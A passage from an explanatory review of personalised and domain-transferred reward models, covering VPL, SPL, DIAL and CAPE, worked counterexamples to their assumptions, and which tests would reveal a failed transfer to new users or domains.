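| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

On UF-P-4, which has four user types, SPL prevented collapse and raised accuracy by about five points. The gain was much smaller when each user supplied only two to four comparisons. In that test, which used a smaller Llama model, SPL scored 58.1% and the model without personalisation scored 56.9%.

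### A latent vector that changes no ranking

On UF-P-2, VPL was no more accurate than a model without personalisation, even though it had not collapsed (91% of its units were active).

For example, suppose the encoder gives users who like brief answers $z = 1$ and users who like detail $z = -1$. A plot would show two clean clusters, and reversing a user's answers would reverse the sign of $z$. Let $q$ be a response's general quality, which is 2 if the response is detailed and 1 if it is brief, and let $b$ be 1 if it is brief and 0 if it is detailed.

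| Reward | Scores for $z = 1$ (detailed, brief) | Scores for $z = -1$ (detailed, brief) | Higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q + 5z$ | 7, 6 | −3, −4 | detailed for everyone |
| $q + 0.2\,zb$ | 2, 1.2 | 2, 0.8 | detailed for everyone |
| $q + 2zb$ | 2, 3 | 2, −1 | the one each user likes |

In the first row, $z$ raises or lowers both scores equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. In the second, $z$ changes the predicted preference for the detailed response from 0.69 to 0.77 but never changes which response is preferred. The encoder is identical in all three rows, so they can't be distinguished by counting active units or plotting $z$. Because $\beta$ is so small, training also does little to remove an unused $z$.

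SPL's extra loss acts only on the encoder, so it can't guarantee that the reward model uses $z$ either. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels and removed SPL's change to the reward model, 80% of the units stayed active but accuracy fell from 61.4% to 58.1%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, reran VPL and SPL on smaller Llama and Qwen models, with four past comparisons per user. The UF-P-2 results from all three studies differ widely:

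| Study and encoder | No personalisation | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VPL study, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| SPL study, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Rerun, Llama 3.2 1B | 49.9% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Rerun, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.9% | 50.2% | 52.7% |

The 62.6% score without personalisation suggests that the SPL study's version of UF-P-2 included pairs on which both types agree, which leaves less room for improvement. The reruns had plenty of room, and the four answers contained enough information for Wang and colleagues' new method to score about 75%. It is unclear why VPL's original gain with GPT-2 didn't carry over to the reruns, which used newer and stronger models.

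Wang and colleagues also tested reward models that receive a user's past comparisons as text in the prompt. They reversed labels in this history in ways that should also reverse the user's next choice, but on average 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models used the history in some way, because including it raised one model's training accuracy on UF-P-2 from 48% to 97%. But that model's accuracy on new pairs was only 53%, so it had probably memorised links between particular histories and answers.

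Their own method changes some of the reward model's weights for each user. For every past comparison, it adds

$$\eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

to a weight matrix, where $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the model's internal vectors for the preferred and rejected responses, $v$ is a direction associated with higher reward and $\eta$ is now a learning rate. Reversing every label changes the sign of the whole update. In the same test, 78% of this method's predictions changed as they should.

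### Moving preferences to a new domain

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use a shared space for domains. Their method, DIAL, needs labelled pairs from a source domain but only unlabelled responses from the target domain. It trains three parts together:

1. A small network called the critic learns to give source text higher scores than target text. Because a penalty limits how steeply its scores can change, the difference in average score estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of embeddings into the other.
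2. The language model changes its embeddings to reduce this distance.
3. A reward head learns from the source comparisons in the usual way, using the same embeddings.

The table compares DIAL with training on source labels alone and with training on target labels. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
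|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal rewrites to original internet posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Short argument fragments to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the first three settings, the two domains were versions of the same data. For example, the researchers machine-translated the Korean, Thai and Chinese text from English, so the better of two answers in English should usually be better in Korean too.

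Moving from simple to complex tasks was much harder, and DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap between training on source labels and training on target labels. A simpler baseline, which added a text-generation loss on the source data without aligning the domains, reached a correlation of 0.562. DIAL was slightly ahead on another measure of correlation, but both differences were within the variation between runs.

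### Why matching two domains can reverse a preference

DIAL makes the two sets of embeddings overlap, but it has no target labels to show which responses people prefer. Suppose that each embedding is a single number:

| Domain | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | −1 |
| Target | −1 | 1 |

In both domains, half the responses are at 1 and half are at −1, so the distance between the domains is zero. A reward of $3z$, where $z$ is now the embedding, ranks every source pair correctly and every target pair wrongly. The matching in PrefO2O has a similar weakness, because it can't distinguish a set of pairs from its mirror image.

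Wu and Choudhury prove a bound that seems to rule this out:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \frac{K}{2}\, W$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $K$ now limits how quickly the reward can change. In the example, the source error is 0.25% and $W$ is zero, so the bound implies a target error of at most 0.25%, but the actual target error is 99.75%. The proof assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains, but it compares only the distributions of individual responses and ignores which response in each pair was preferred. The bound needs the preferred responses to match across the two domains, and the rejected responses to match separately.

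Wu and Choudhury give an example of this danger. The source task is to find the vegetable in a list of fruits, and the target task is to find the fruit in a list of vegetables. A model could align fruits with vegetables and still learn only "not fruit", which is the wrong rule for the target. When they tested tasks like this with five food groups, DIAL found the odd item 56% of the time on average, compared with 32% for training on source labels alone and 20% for guessing. Alignment therefore helped in these tests, although the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

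Matching source and target responses also causes problems when the two sets contain different shares of good responses. If half the source responses are good but 80% of the target responses are, matching the sets perfectly puts some good target responses among bad source ones. This could matter when developers use DIAL to update a reward model as a language model improves. Wu and Choudhury tested such updates on 227 prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, and the language model still learned faster with DIAL than without it.

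### Asking new users about stated criteria

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces comparisons with direct questions about criteria, such as whether the user wants humour or formal definitions. Its method, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles how preferences on different criteria are related. It then asks a new user five questions, chosen from 15 criteria, and predicts the other answers.

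In an invented example, half of all users are casual and half are formal. Casual users want a conversational tone 80% of the time and humour 70% of the time, while formal users want each 10% of the time. Before any questions, the chance that a user wants humour is 40%. If the user rejects a conversational tone, the chance that they are casual falls to 18% and the chance that they want humour falls to 21%. CAPE makes this kind of update after each answer, then asks the question that should be most informative.

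The researchers tested CAPE with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. GPT-4.1 wrote a response based on each predicted profile and judged how well each response suited the user. On a scale where a generic response scores 0 and a response based on the user's true profile scores 100, CAPE averaged 80.8, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5.

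But using the average preferences of other users, without asking any questions, scored about 75.5, so the five questions added only about five points. Choosing them adaptively instead of at random saved one question.

CAPE also needs a lot of data before it can be used for new users. Each kind of problem had 80 training problems with 50 users each, for a total of 4,000 profiles, or up to 60,000 ratings across 15 criteria. If real people had to supply these ratings, the effort would be justified only if it saved enough effort for later users.

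Stated criteria avoid the problem of reversed direction, because a high rating always means the user wants that quality. Users can also see and correct a wrong prediction, which they can't do with an unlabelled latent vector. But the fixed list of criteria may leave out something the user cares about.

### Which tests would expose a failed transfer

| Method | What is new in the test | Source of the preferences | Sign of failure |
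|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, text | users of two known types | a rule about summary length | new-user accuracy near 55% |
| VPL and SPL | prompts, with known user types | ratings from a language model | accuracy no higher than without personalisation |
| DIAL | language, style, examples or task | existing preference labels and human essay scores | no gain over source labels alone, or accuracy below 50% if the direction is reversed |
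| CAPE | problems | simulated users | no gain over average preferences |

None of the personalisation tests in the table includes real people whose preferences differ in unexpected ways. PAL's test would reveal a failure to place new users within the known range, but not a failure on users outside it. DIAL's tests would reveal a reversed preference because the researchers had target labels. A developer without target labels would have to collect some to run the same check.

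Accuracy averaged over all users can also hide a failure on new ones. Wang and colleagues ran one test with equal numbers of questions from familiar and new simulated users but reported only the combined accuracy. Their method's 61% could mean 61% for both groups, or 70% for familiar users and 52% for new ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports the two groups separately.

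*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) tests the latent vector more directly by replacing a user's vector with another user's or with the average vector, while keeping the model and the test questions fixed. If the results don't get worse, the vector contains nothing useful about that user. Removing the vector is a weaker test, because a model trained with one may perform badly without it even if the vector was the same for everyone.

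The best test would apply this check to real people, on pairs where they disagree. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) provides a suitable setting. It splits 40 human annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups of 20, trains the reward model on one group, and adapts it to each person in the other with 50 comparisons. That is far more than the two to eight questions VPL needed for its simulated users.
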